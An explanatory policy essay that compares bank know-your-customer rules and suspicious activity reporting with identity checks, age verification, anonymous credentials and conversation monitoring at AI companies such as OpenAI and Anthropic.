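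The lawyer Solveig Singleton (1999) argued in *"Know Your Customer" as Incoherent Privacy Policy* that the rule amounted to social control. She compared banks to the neighbourhood committees that informed on residents in communist China, though she accepted that US banks would not be serving a party programme, which is a large difference. Her examples of function creep were more persuasive. The US government had used census data to find Japanese Americans for internment, and Social Security numbers had spread far beyond the payroll tax for which officials introduced them. These cases made it reasonable to fear later misuse, but they were not evidence that the bank regulators had a hidden plan.

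BankersOnline's *Process is Everything*, a trade newsletter article, blamed the rule's failure partly on presentation, arguing that people would probably have applauded the rule if the agencies had described it as a way to protect customers' privacy. This seems doubtful. At a congressional hearing, published as the House Judiciary Committee's *"Know Your Customer" Rules* (2000), Representative William Delahunt accepted that banks should report possible crimes that came to their attention. He objected to banks profiling millions of innocent people to find criminals, and a friendlier description of the rule would not have answered that objection.

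### Why the agencies withdrew it

The four agencies dropped the proposal on 23 March 1999. The FDIC gave the public's "overwhelming objections" as its reason, but it also faced pressure from the Senate, which had voted 88–0 against the rule, and from the industry. Every bank and banking trade group that commented to the FDIC had opposed the rule, citing the cost and the loss of customers to financial firms it didn't cover, as well as privacy.

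Even one of the sponsors had turned against the rule. John Hawke, who ran the OCC, told Congress that the risk of "lasting damage on our banking system" outweighed any small gain for law enforcement. He warned in the OCC's *Comptroller Says "Know-Your-Customer" Rule Should Be Rejected* (1999) that customers would come to see their banks as an extension of the police. He also said surveys had found that many people without bank accounts stayed away because they wanted confidentiality.

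It is therefore hard to say how much the public's reaction achieved by itself, but it probably changed politicians' minds. Murphy records that in 1998 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required the Treasury to issue know-your-customer rules. By March 1999, the House Banking Committee was voting to block them.

The withdrawal changed less than many protesters may have thought. Banks still had to report suspicious transactions, and Nojeim quoted a Federal Reserve manual that called it "imperative" for them to adopt know-your-customer procedures even though no regulation required them to. The Libertarian Party warned that officials could quietly bring the rule back once the outcry had died down.

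### The rule that became law

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. Section 326 required the Treasury and the financial regulators to set minimum standards for identifying customers. The Treasury Department's *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions* (2003) set those standards, which banks had to follow from October 2003.

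| | 1998 proposal | Section 326 rule, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Establish who customers are | Collect a name, address, date of birth and identification number, and verify the person's identity |
| Source of money | Find out where it comes from | No such duty |
| Behaviour | Learn what is normal for a customer and watch for departures | No such duty |
| Government lists | No such duty | Check customers against lists of suspected terrorists |
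| Legal basis | Regulators' existing powers | A specific order from Congress |
| Comments on the proposal | 254,394 to the FDIC alone | About 500 to all the agencies together |

Most of the 500 comments came from banks and their trade associations. A few individuals objected to giving a Social Security number, while others hoped the checks would reduce identity theft.

The low number of comments could mean that the public accepted the new rule, which required less than the failed one and had an obvious purpose after the attacks. But people also had less to gain by commenting, because the agencies had no power to drop a duty that Congress had imposed. The rule covered banks, credit unions and stockbrokers, so customers had few ways to avoid it.

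Another batch of comments is poor evidence that people liked having their identities checked. In July 2003, the Treasury asked whether firms should have to keep photocopies of identity documents and whether it should forbid some foreign documents. It received more than 34,000 comments, and most opposed any change to the rule. The Treasury Department's *Customer Identification Programs for Financial Institutions* (2003) explains that virtually all the comments on foreign documents concerned a Mexican consular card, and that many were about immigration.

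After twenty years, identity checks at banks probably have what Suchman calls cognitive legitimacy. That may have made it easier to extend them later. Much of what people rejected in 1999 is now law. A 2016 Treasury rule requires banks to understand the purpose of each customer relationship, use that to build a risk profile, and monitor for suspicious transactions. The Libertarian Party's warning was partly right, although the Treasury made this change openly.

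### How suspicious activity reports work

A bank must file a suspicious activity report when it suspects that a transaction of at least $5,000 involves illegal money, is meant to evade the reporting laws, or has no apparent lawful purpose. It must also report a transaction that is unusual for the customer if it can find no reasonable explanation. The report identifies the customer and describes what looked wrong. It goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury agency. 464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies can search FinCEN's database.

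The law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them, because a launderer who learned of a report could move the money or destroy evidence. But innocent customers also never find out, so they cannot correct a mistake.

Banks have good reason to report too much. Nojeim explained that a bank risks heavy penalties if it fails to report a suspicious transaction, while the law protects it from being sued over the reports it makes. Banks and other firms filed about 110,000 reports in the system's first 18 months. In fiscal year 2025 they filed 4.8 million, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Part of the growth came from adding more kinds of business to the system, but the number of reports also rose every year from 2022 to 2025.

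Firms must separately report cash transactions of more than $10,000, whether or not they look suspicious. They filed 21.5 million of these reports in 2025. People arguing about whether the system works often add these to suspicious activity reports, even though only the latter involve judgement about the customer.

### Whether the reports catch criminals

Nobody has a good figure for the share of suspicious activity reports that investigators use, and the available measures are indirect. The ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) reported a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, that law enforcement agencies largely don't record how they use financial reports or whether the reports affect the outcome of a case.

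| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Searches of FinCEN's data in fiscal 2025 | 63.9 million | Whether a search found anything useful |
| Cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023 that law enforcement opened through FinCEN's portal | About 5.4% | Suspicious activity reports, and use through agencies' own systems |
| Criminal investigations at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in fiscal 2025 that began with a financial report | 11.7% | Investigations by other agencies |
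| IRS criminal investigations opened in fiscal 2025 whose main subject appeared in a financial report | 88.6% | Whether the report made any difference |
| Active FBI international terrorism investigations linked to a suspicious activity or cash report | 15.1% | Whether the report started or advanced the investigation |

The figure for cash reports comes from the GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), and the others come from FinCEN. The last row is the most relevant to AI companies that hope to prevent mass violence. The corresponding share for the FBI's complex financial crime programme was 38.8%, so the reports seem more closely connected with financial crimes.

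Critics focus on how few investigations begin with a report. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Anthony (2026) estimated in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* that all the financial reports filed in 2025 led to only about 275 IRS criminal investigations. This estimate is slightly low because it counts only investigations that began with a suspicious activity report. With cash and other reports included, Anthony's method gives about 308, or one investigation for every 93,000 reports. The method also depends on a guess about the total number of IRS investigations, and FinCEN did not publish an equivalent figure for the FBI.

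Anthony argues that if most reports become useful only after the police suspect someone, the police should get a warrant for the records. But investigators may not know which bank to ask, and a central database can show them an account they had never heard of. In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 users, 91% said the data had revealed previously unknown information, but FinCEN cautions that low response rates may make the results less useful.

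The costs are also uncertain. Anthony cites an estimate that financial institutions spend $59 billion a year on compliance. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, and it covers work against financial crime in general, so these reports account for only part of the total.

In 2011, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of laundered money worldwide. This figure is uncertain because the total amount of laundered money is itself a rough estimate. Customer checks may also deter some crimes by making the proceeds too hard to launder, which a seizure rate doesn't capture, but nobody has measured how much laundering would take place without the checks.

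The benefit is much clearer when someone has already reported a crime and the authorities know which payment to look for. When victims of online fraud report a theft quickly, FinCEN works with foreign agencies to stop the transfer. In fiscal 2025, victims reported losses of $362.6 million through this programme. Its partners froze half of that and returned $95.5 million.

### People who lose their accounts

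Some harms of customer checks took years to become a public issue. A bank that fears a penalty can protect itself by closing any account that looks risky, even without proof of wrongdoing. Money-transfer firms and charities that work in conflict zones have complained of this for years. The customer may be unable to receive wages or pay rent, and often gets no explanation. Sometimes the bank can't give one without revealing that it has filed a report.

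In Britain, the issue became a national scandal in 2023 when the private bank Coutts closed the accounts of the politician Nigel Farage. The BBC, relying on a source, reported that he no longer had enough money to qualify as a customer. Farage then used data protection law to obtain the bank's internal file, which discussed his political views at length and described them as out of line with the bank's values. Alison Rose, chief executive of Coutts's parent company, NatWest, admitted she was the BBC's source and resigned.

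A law firm that NatWest hired later concluded that the closure was lawful and mainly commercial, but that Farage's views had also played a part, as he had suspected. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British banks, asked firms for data, and none reported closing an account mainly because of a customer's politics. This finding relied on the firms' own reports, and it did little to settle the argument because people had just seen the head of a bank give a misleading explanation.

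The British government responded with a rule that, for contracts made from 28 April 2026, banks must normally give 90 days' notice and specific reasons before they close an account. Exceptions include cases where an explanation would break the rules against alerting a suspected criminal, so the customers under the most serious suspicion may still be told nothing.

The American dispute over "debanking" is about who is responsible for banks closing customers' accounts. Conservatives and cryptocurrency businesses accused regulators of pressing banks to drop lawful customers, in particular by warning them about "reputation risk", the danger that a customer would make the bank look bad. Anthony blames the financial reporting system for at least some closures. It is hard for anyone outside the bank to tell which explanation is right, because a closure looks the same to the customer whether a secret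 report or politics caused it.

In March 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop considering reputation risk, and the other federal bank regulators made similar changes. In August, President Trump signed an executive order that told regulators to look for banks that had refused customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. These measures restrict one reason for closing an account, but banks can still be penalized for missing a money launderer and still may not tell customers that they have reported them.

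The Farage case and the argument over reputation risk illustrate a problem with secrecy. If a bank can close accounts without giving reasons, customers have no good way to find out whether it is abusing that power. Neither example is direct evidence against identity checks, because a bank can reject a customer for political or commercial reasons even without anti-money-laundering laws.

### What carries over to AI

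People already compare AI safeguards to customer checks in banking, and some have claimed that an identity vendor files suspicious activity reports on chatbot users. Parts of the comparison hold up well. The contrast between 1999 and 2003 suggests that people tolerate a check on entry more easily than a lasting record of their normal behavior, although the September 11 attacks make this less certain. An AI company that only needs to know who someone is should avoid also collecting a profile of them.

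AI companies could also face an incentive to report too much. If the public blames a company for failing to report a killer, but never hears about the harmless users it did report, its staff will learn to report doubtful cases. The company can counteract this by asking the police what became of each report and publishing the totals. It should arrange this from the start, since US agencies still can't say how useful most bank reports are after nearly thirty years of collecting them.

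AI companies are freer than banks to tell people they have been reported. The ban on disclosing a suspicious activity report does not generally apply to a company that refers a chatbot user to the police on its own initiative. Nojeim proposed in 1999 that bank customers should receive a copy of any report that investigators had not used within a year. An AI company could adopt a similar rule, with exceptions for live investigations and for cases where notice could put someone in danger. The objection is that a dangerous user who receives a notice will learn something about how the company detects people.

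The comparison is weakest on what counts as suspicious. A bank looks at completed or attempted transactions, which have an amount, a sender and a recipient. The law sets thresholds and defines the crimes the bank looks for. Even so, millions of reports lead to few known investigations. A conversation with an AI model may contain a plan, a joke, a scene from a novel or a frightening thought the user wants to be rid of. No law specifies which of these a company should treat like a suspicious payment.

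The idea of a normal pattern also works less well for chatbots than for banks. Someone who receives the same salary every month gives the bank a useful baseline, but a person who asks a chatbot about tax on Monday and poisons on Tuesday may just be reading a detective story. A company that treated changes of subject as warning signs would mostly flag people who were just curious.

AI companies also cannot assume that courts will treat conversations like bank records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to extend its reasoning about bank records to the location history held by mobile phone companies, because that history reveals so much about a person's life. A long series of private conversations may reveal even more. Courts have not yet settled how far the Fourth Amendment protects such conversations from the government.

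AI users also have more alternatives than bank customers do. Hawke worried that bank customers would move to financial firms that the 1998 rule did not cover, and the 2003 rule closed much of that gap. Open-weight models leave a similar gap in AI that is much harder to close, so a strict rule for the main services may drive away more of the people it targets than the same rule would in banking.

Some AI misuse is harder to reverse than bank fraud, which strengthens the case for safeguards. Banks and police can sometimes freeze and return a stolen payment, as they did with a quarter of the losses that fraud victims reported to FinCEN's programme in 2025. But nobody can take back instructions for a weapon once a user has read them. For the most dangerous material, a report filed afterwards is a poor substitute for a refusal or a check beforehand, even if the check annoys people who would never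 have misused the answer.

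## Choosing an identity check

An identity check can require one fact, such as whether someone is over 18, or a passport, which reveals many more. How much a company needs to know depends on the misuse it wants to prevent. The company also has to decide whom to check, what triggers a check, who keeps the data and for how long, and what happens to people who refuse or fail.

### What the check has to prove

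A company that wants to keep children away from sexual role-play needs to know only users' ages. To stop banned users from opening new accounts, it needs to establish uniqueness, meaning that each person gets only one account, which it can do without learning names. A real name is useful when the police may have to find someone afterwards, and it may deter people who know they could be traced. Nationality matters when a government has barred foreigners from a model, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026. Professional standing matters when a company reserves riskier tools for people with a legitimate use for them, such as the security researchers OpenAI vets.

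Companies often ask for a document and a selfie whatever the purpose, because a single process can establish several of these facts at once. As a result, someone who only had to prove their age also hands over their name, a document number and a picture of their face.

### Who is asked, and what triggers the request

OpenAI started with developers, introducing a document check in April 2025 for organisations that wanted its most advanced models. It said the check would reduce unsafe use, as Singh (2025) reported. One document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). This limit was a rough test of uniqueness, since a banned developer could not use the same passport to verify five shell companies in a week. OpenAI has since tightened the limit, and each person can now verify only one account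 or organisation, according to its *API Organization Verification*. Because the request depends on which product a customer wants, the customer has little reason to take it as an accusation.

OpenAI started predicting the ages of ordinary ChatGPT users in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes software that uses the age of the account, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age to estimate whether they are under 18. When the software is unsure, OpenAI applies the protections for teenagers. Adults can remove them by sending a selfie to Persona, the contractor that Anthropic also uses.

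OpenAI published no accuracy figures with the announcement, and even a fairly accurate system can restrict many adults. Suppose one account in ten belongs to a child, and the software correctly classifies 90% of both children and adults. Out of 1,000 accounts, it would flag 90 children and 90 adults. YouTube's age software has also wrongly restricted adults, according to the OECD's *YouTube's AI Age Verification System Falsely Restricts Adult Users* (2025).

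Age prediction spares most adults from showing a document, but only because OpenAI inspects how everyone behaves. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, lists the "general topics you talk about" among the possible signals, a signal that the January announcement did not mention. Users who dislike this can stop the prediction by verifying their age, if that option is available to them, but verification also requires them to give up some privacy.

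Anthropic took a third approach in April 2026, when it introduced document checks for people whose behaviour looked suspicious. A spokesperson said the checks applied to "a small number of cases" with signs of fraud or abuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). Most people are never asked, but anyone who is can infer that Anthropic suspects them of something, and some of them will be harmless. In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, people gave less when they took a required minimum as a sign of distrust, and a document request under this approach is such a sign.

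### Who keeps the data, and for how long

OpenAI clearly explains how its age check handles personal data. Persona deletes the document or selfie within seven days, and OpenAI receives only the user's date of birth or estimated age. Users can cover the document number before uploading the picture.

Anthropic is less specific about data retention. According to CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users*, Anthropic's privacy policy gives no retention periods for documents, selfies or facial geometry templates (measurements that software uses to match faces). What appears to be an earlier version of Anthropic's help page said that Persona would delete data within limits set by Anthropic, but did not give the limits.

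Face data also creates a legal risk for the company. An Illinois law penalizes companies $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for collecting it without proper consent, and Facebook settled a case under that law for $650 million (The Next Web, *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, 2026).

Keeping identity documents for only a short time works only if the limit covers every copy. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a customer-service contractor and might have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Discord used the contractor to review appeals about age, so people who challenged a mistake about their age faced an extra risk.

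The argument for keeping data longer is that a company needs to recognise a banned person who returns with the same passport. It can do that without keeping the picture, by using a secret key to turn the document number into a code, storing the code and deleting everything else. If someone uses the same document again, it will produce the same code. The company has to protect the key well, because anyone who stole it along with the codes could try every possible document number until one matched.

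### What happens after a refusal or failure

Adults who ignore OpenAI's request to prove their age can usually keep using ChatGPT with the teenage protections on. KGI's *Age Assurance Online* (2026), a technical assessment of age checks, distinguishes services that give minors safer settings from services that block them. It notes that minors may have less incentive to get around safer settings if the settings don't spoil the service. The same should hold for adults flagged by mistake, who lose some functions until they verify but keep their accounts and their work.

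Organisations that fail OpenAI's check also keep their existing access, but OpenAI does not let staff override the result and does not explain individual decisions. On its developer forum, a user called ryanlldridge described submitting a screen capture instead of a photograph of the document, and then being unable to try again. A fraudster might well submit the same thing, but a second attempt would let honest people correct the mistake. OpenAI also has a general identity check for users whose eligibility it wants to confirm, and says in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it can make no exceptions to it.

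Anthropic allows several attempts at its identity check and then offers a help form. Its help page does not explain what happens to someone who refuses the check. Banned users can appeal, and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* says they can still log in to delete their account or export data.

Appeals are hard to interpret from the outside. Between July and December 2025, before the document checks began, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. About 3.6% of bans led to an appeal, and 3.3% of appeals succeeded. The success rate may be low because the bans were accurate or because the reviewers were strict. Many of the accounts were probably spam that nobody wanted back, which would help explain the low appeal rate. A company could learn more by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of bans, including those that nobody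 appealed.

### Stated scope and actual terms

In June 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson, Thariq Shihipar, said the identity requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to keep access. The privacy policy that took effect on 8 July is much broader. ConductAtlas's comparison of the old and new terms shows that Anthropic added "In certain circumstances, we may ask you to verify your age or identity." Anthropic's help page mentions access to "certain capabilities" and "routine platform integrity checks", neither of which requires suspicion. The new terms cover the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

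Companies have reason to write broad terms, since a precise list of triggers would help attackers avoid them and need constant revision. But vague terms encourage people to guess at the reasons for a check. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) suggested that Anthropic wanted the checks in order to bring back the models the US government had blocked for foreigners. Shihipar said the policy was unrelated to those models. Anthropic could have named its reasons in general terms, such as suspected fraud or a legal duty, without revealing its detection methods.

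Anthropic's promises about disclosure also differ. Its help page promises to share identity data outside the company and its contractors only when legally required. But the July privacy policy allows Anthropic to give personal data to the authorities when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, deal with illegal activity or enforce its terms. Read literally, the policy would let Anthropic hand over a passport scan without a legal order. Anthropic may intend the narrower promise to apply to identity data, but the policy's wording gives users reason to worry.

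In October 2026, some Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, reported that Anthropic had suspended their accounts after identity checks. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not confirmed nationality as the reason. Anthropic promises on its help page to use the checks only to confirm who people are, so suspending accounts over nationality would break that promise. If nationality wasn't the reason, a short explanation to the people affected could have prevented the suspicion.

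### How users reacted

Much of the evidence about users' reactions comes from online threads. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quoted an AI-written summary of a single Reddit thread, which described the community as "overwhelmingly against" Anthropic's new policy. The summary shows which objections people raised, including objections to the choice of Persona, which shares an investor with Anthropic, but not how many users agreed with them.

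When a screenshot of a ChatGPT identity prompt circulated in June, some commenters compared it to opening a bank account and others talked about switching to models that run on their own computers. OpenAI had announced age prediction the day it launched, but 新智元's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* (2026), a Chinese article that collected these comments, told readers that there had been no announcement. People who never see a public notice can still believe that the company acted in secret.

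Discord's reversal is stronger evidence than comments are. It chose Persona for age checks in February 2026, then reversed the decision after users objected. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many people abandoned a check or cancelled an account because of one. In *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the consultancy Forrester expects some users to leave for services without checks or for models they run themselves. It also lists "easier and more accurate user correlation and activity tracking" among the benefits for Anthropic, though critics could use the same words to describe what they fear.

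### Compulsory identification in South Korea and China

South Korea tested whether identification makes people behave better. From 2007 it required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them comment, and in 2009 it extended the rule to sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day. Users could still post under a pseudonym, but the website's operator knew who they were.

Identification had a small or uncertain effect on abuse. According to official figures reported by the newspaper Chosun Ilbo, malicious comments made up 13.9% of the total in 2007 and fell by only 0.9 percentage points the next year. But *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho, Kim and Acquisti, 2012) found a significant overall reduction in abusive language. Neither result shows that identification would stop someone planning a serious crime, since rude commenters and attackers have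 very different reasons to hide.

The law's drawbacks were easier to see. Google switched off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube instead of verifying users. Users could get around the restriction by changing their country setting. In July 2011, hackers stole data on about 35 million users of two services run by SK Communications, in a country of about 50 million people. The stolen data included resident registration numbers, which Koreans use for many official purposes. The law was only partly to blame, because Korean websites had collected these numbers before 2007.

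South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down the rule unanimously in August 2012. It found no clear evidence that the rule had reduced illegal posts, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites. The rule also kept out people without a registration number and increased the risk of leaks. Before it faces a legal challenge or a breach, an AI company would do well to ask whether its own check reduces misuse, drives users to other services, excludes people who lack the required ID, or puts personal data at risk.

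In China, identity checks do serve social control. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires social media and messaging services to verify users' real identities. It also bans content that the authorities consider a threat to state power or social order, and requires companies to help the police. Rules in force since January 2023 extend identity checks to services that generate text, images or audio with AI. *Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China* (Fu, Chan and Chau, 2013) studied an earlier real-name policy on the social network Weibo and found signs that it had stopped some users from writing about social and political subjects.

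The Chinese checks also help the police catch fraudsters, so they resemble checks elsewhere in their technology and part of their purpose. The main difference is that the Chinese state punishes political speech and no independent court controls police access to the records. A designer should therefore ask who could demand the identity data, and for which offences, in every country where the service operates.

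### British age checks

Since 25 July 2025, the United Kingdom has required websites that show pornography or other material harmful to children to use effective age checks. In a YouGov poll taken soon afterwards, 69% of respondents supported the new rules and 22% opposed them, but only 24% thought the rules would be effective. People can evidently support a safeguard they don't expect to work. This support may depend on the aim of protecting children, and may not carry over to a check that adults must pass to use a chatbot.

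Many people avoided the checks by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. The regulator Ofcom estimated that daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 before the rules to more than 1.4 million in August, then fell to about 900,000 by November. The increase includes adults who didn't want to show identification, so it doesn't measure how many children got past the checks. The number may have fallen because some people gave up on avoiding the checks or found sites without any.

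A check is even weaker if companies rarely apply it. Australia banned under-16s from social media in 2025 and let platforms choose how to check age. According to Open Terms Archive's *Age Restrictions on Internet Platforms*, Snapchat blocked about 450,000 accounts there and let users prove their age with a bank account, an identity document or a face scan. But in a test described in Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026), platforms did not ask for proof from any of 50 accounts that claimed to be 16, so a child could get around the ban by lying about their age.

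### Proving an age without giving a name

Cryptography can remove much of the data from an age check. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Combined with a signed credential, it can show in five steps that a person is over 18.

1. The person shows an identity document once to an issuer, such as a bank or a government office.
2. The issuer puts the date of birth into a digital credential, together with a public key that belongs to the person's phone, and signs it. Only the issuer can produce this signature, but anyone can check it.
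3. When the person visits a restricted service, the service sends the phone a cut-off date and a random number.
4. The phone proves that it holds a credential with a valid signature, that the date of birth in it falls on or before the cut-off, and that it has used the secret key matching the credential to sign the random number.
5. The service checks the proof with the issuer's public key. It learns that the person is old enough, but sees no name, date of birth or signature.

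The random number prevents someone from recording a proof and using it again.

A phone can prove that it knows a secret number without revealing it, using a method that the cryptographer Claus Schnorr published in 1989. In an example with small numbers, the phone's secret is 7, and each power of 2 is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The phone's public key is 13, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128. The phone picks a random number, 5, and sends 9, the remainder of 2⁵ = 32. The service replies with a random challenge, 3. The phone multiplies its secret by the challenge and adds its random number, which makes 26. Because the remainders repeat every 11 powers, it can instead send 4, the remainder of 26 after division by 11.

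The service then checks whether 2⁴ and 9 × 13³ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 16, so the proof is valid. The service never receives the 7, because the random 5 disguises it. Someone who didn't know the 7 could only pass by guessing the challenge in advance. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work out the secret from the public key or guess the challenge.

To prove that someone is old enough, the phone must also subtract the date of birth from the cut-off date and prove that the result is not negative. One way is to write the difference in days as 15 binary digits and prove, without revealing the digits, that each is a 0 or a 1 and that together they represent that difference. A negative number can't be written this way, so a child's phone could not produce the proof.

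Companies can already use this technology. Google released its software for zero-knowledge age proofs in July 2025, as Stapelberg (2025) announced in *Opening up 'Zero-Knowledge Proof' technology to promote privacy in age assurance*.

### The European age-verification app

The European Commission presented a free age-verification app in April 2026. National governments appoint the issuers, which can be banks, post offices or digital identity providers. According to Reuters, a website receives only a yes or no, and the issuer does not learn which website requested it. Each proof works once, and there is no central database. Ververis (2026) explains in *O que é preciso saber sobre a App de Verificação de idade* that seven countries are piloting the app and that the Commission has asked all member states to offer it by the end of 2026, either separately or inside a digital identity wallet.

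An issuer can provide single-use proofs without zero-knowledge cryptography by signing a batch of tokens that each state only "over 18". The phone then uses one token per visit. This is simpler, but an issuer that secretly kept copies could match them with tokens collected by a website and identify the visitor. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this matching because the website never sees the signature.

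AI companies may soon have to decide whether to accept the app. The Commission's proposed Kids Act would extend age checks to AI services as well as social media, app stores and games (Burt, 2026, *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*). Anthropic's identity check and OpenAI's organisation check reject digital identity cards and mobile driving licences. Rejecting them makes sense if the user submits a picture of a screen, which is easy to fake. But a signed credential is much harder to forge, and a company that accepted one could collect less data.

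### Showing that someone is one real person

An age proof does not stop a banned adult from opening another account. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer gives each person at most one credential. The holder has a different pseudonym at each service, and the issuer and services cannot link the pseudonyms, even if they cooperate.

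A company can enforce bans without learning who its users are by relying on a credential that stores a secret number. The user's phone combines the number with the name of the service to produce a code, and uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the number comes from a valid credential. The same person always gets the same code at one service and a different code at every other. If the company bans the code, the person can't return with a new email address. This could prevent most of the ban evasion that a passport scan would prevent.

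Personhood credentials make mistaken bans more serious, because the person banned can't start again. A company that uses them therefore needs a better appeals process than one whose bans are easy to evade.

Limiting each person to one credential creates its own legitimacy problem, because the issuer must detect people who apply twice. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, does this by scanning people's irises. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data there in March 2024, and a Kenyan court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data in 2025. A government could use its civil register instead, but people who distrust the government may not see that as an improvement.

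### Limits of anonymous credentials

Users and companies still have to trust the issuer. A corrupt issuer could sell credentials, and a government could deny credentials to its opponents or revoke the ones they have. A company can reduce this risk by accepting several independent issuers, although one person could then obtain several personhood credentials.

People can also lend or sell their credentials. An adult can unlock a phone for a child, and a criminal group can pay strangers for the use of their credentials. Tying each credential to one phone and requiring a face or fingerprint to unlock it makes this less convenient. But a state-backed group that wants 50 accounts can probably find 50 people willing to sell. Personhood credentials therefore hinder large-scale abuse more than they hinder a determined attacker, who may need only one account.

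The most serious drawback of anonymity is that it also protects a user who is planning a massacre. If the company sees a credible threat from someone with an anonymous credential, it has no name to give the police. A system could encrypt the name and divide the key between, for instance, a court and an independent ombudsman, so that neither could decrypt it alone. Some users will object that this creates the power they fear, and they are right, because a later government could change the conditions for using the key. The case for traceability is strongest for capabilities that could help someone kill many people, and weak for ordinary conversation.

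An anonymous age proof may also leave users identifiable. A paying subscriber has usually given the company a card number, and conversations often contain names, workplaces and medical details. The proof only prevents the age check from adding to this information.

Finally, users may not trust the cryptography. Few people can check a zero-knowledge proof, and someone who has just shown a passport to an issuer may assume that the website can see it. In the experiment by Tran and colleagues, participants rated data sharing below the neutral midpoint even with consent and anonymity, so good technology may gain a company only a little goodwill. Publishing the code lets independent experts look for faults and report them publicly, but it won't satisfy people who object to the check itself. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren't Age Verification Silver Bullets* (Barnett, 2026), written for the Electronic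 Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes age-verification laws, argues against relying on the technology.

### Comparing the checks

An anonymous age proof or a personhood credential will usually be enough for a general chatbot, with a document check for people who can't use either. A company has better reason to require a name when it offers a capability so dangerous that the police would need to trace anyone who misused it. It should offer alternatives to whichever check it chooses, since roughly 800 million people worldwide have no official proof of identity.

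| Check | Misuse it can help prevent | Data exposed | People it may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age prediction from behaviour | Children using adult functions | Habits and possibly topics of conversation, for every account | Adults whose behaviour resembles a teenager's, until they verify |
| Age estimate from a selfie | Children using adult functions | A picture of the face, usually held by a contractor | Adults who look young and people without a camera |
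| Anonymous "over 18" proof | Children using adult functions | A yes or no to the service, and a document to the issuer | People without a suitable phone or document |
| Personhood credential | Mass accounts and return after a ban | A code that works at one service, and proof of identity to the issuer | People no issuer covers, and anyone banned by mistake |
| Document and selfie | Return after a ban, and crimes that fear of being traced would deter | Name, date of birth, document number and face | People without an accepted document, and those who fear exposure, such as dissidents |
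| Nationality check | Use by people a government has barred | Nationality, and usually the whole document | Harmless users with the wrong passport |
| Professional vetting | Access to dangerous tools by people with no legitimate need for them | Name, employer and intended work | Students, independent researchers and people in countries with few recognised institutions |

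## Monitoring conversations and reporting users to the police

A company can use an identity check to learn who is using its model, but it has to examine conversations to find out what that person is planning. It may then pass some of those conversations to the police. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into five stages: the conversation, automated detection, human review, referral, and later use by investigators and courts. At each stage, someone new sees what the user wrote or uses it for a new purpose.

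### From a message to a trial

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has bought a rifle and that his former employer will be sorry. The company stores his words, but at first only the model processes them. He probably thinks of the conversation as private, as did most of the ChatGPT users Tran and colleagues surveyed.

Software then scans his message along with everyone else's, and no employee sees anything yet. OpenAI's tools include classifiers, which sort text into categories such as "threat" and "harmless", and models that reason about what a message means. The designer has to decide how suspicious a message must look before the software flags it, and how much of a user's history it uses. OpenAI notes that a message can seem harmless by itself but worrying as part of a pattern across conversations. Software that looks for patterns could connect the rifle with last week's question about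 the employer's opening hours, but this requires the company to keep and analyse more of what everyone writes.

If the software flags the man, a trained employee reads the message and the conversation around it. OpenAI limits what reviewers can see of a user's information and requires them to keep it confidential. In the most serious cases, staff assess the risk using "structured criteria" that the company has not published. The designer chooses how much a reviewer can see and whether one person can decide alone. A reviewer who sees more context can recognise that a user is writing a novel, but may also learn about the user's debts and illnesses.

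After a referral, the police have all or part of the conversation and usually the account details. US law allows companies to share this information but doesn't require it. The Stored Communications Act lets providers share customers' data voluntarily in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Congress wrote the act with services such as email in mind, and Cheon and colleagues leave open whether it covers chatbots. The company has to decide how serious a threat must be, how much to send and who should get it. To find the man with the rifle, the police need his threat, name and location, but not a year of conversations about his marriage.

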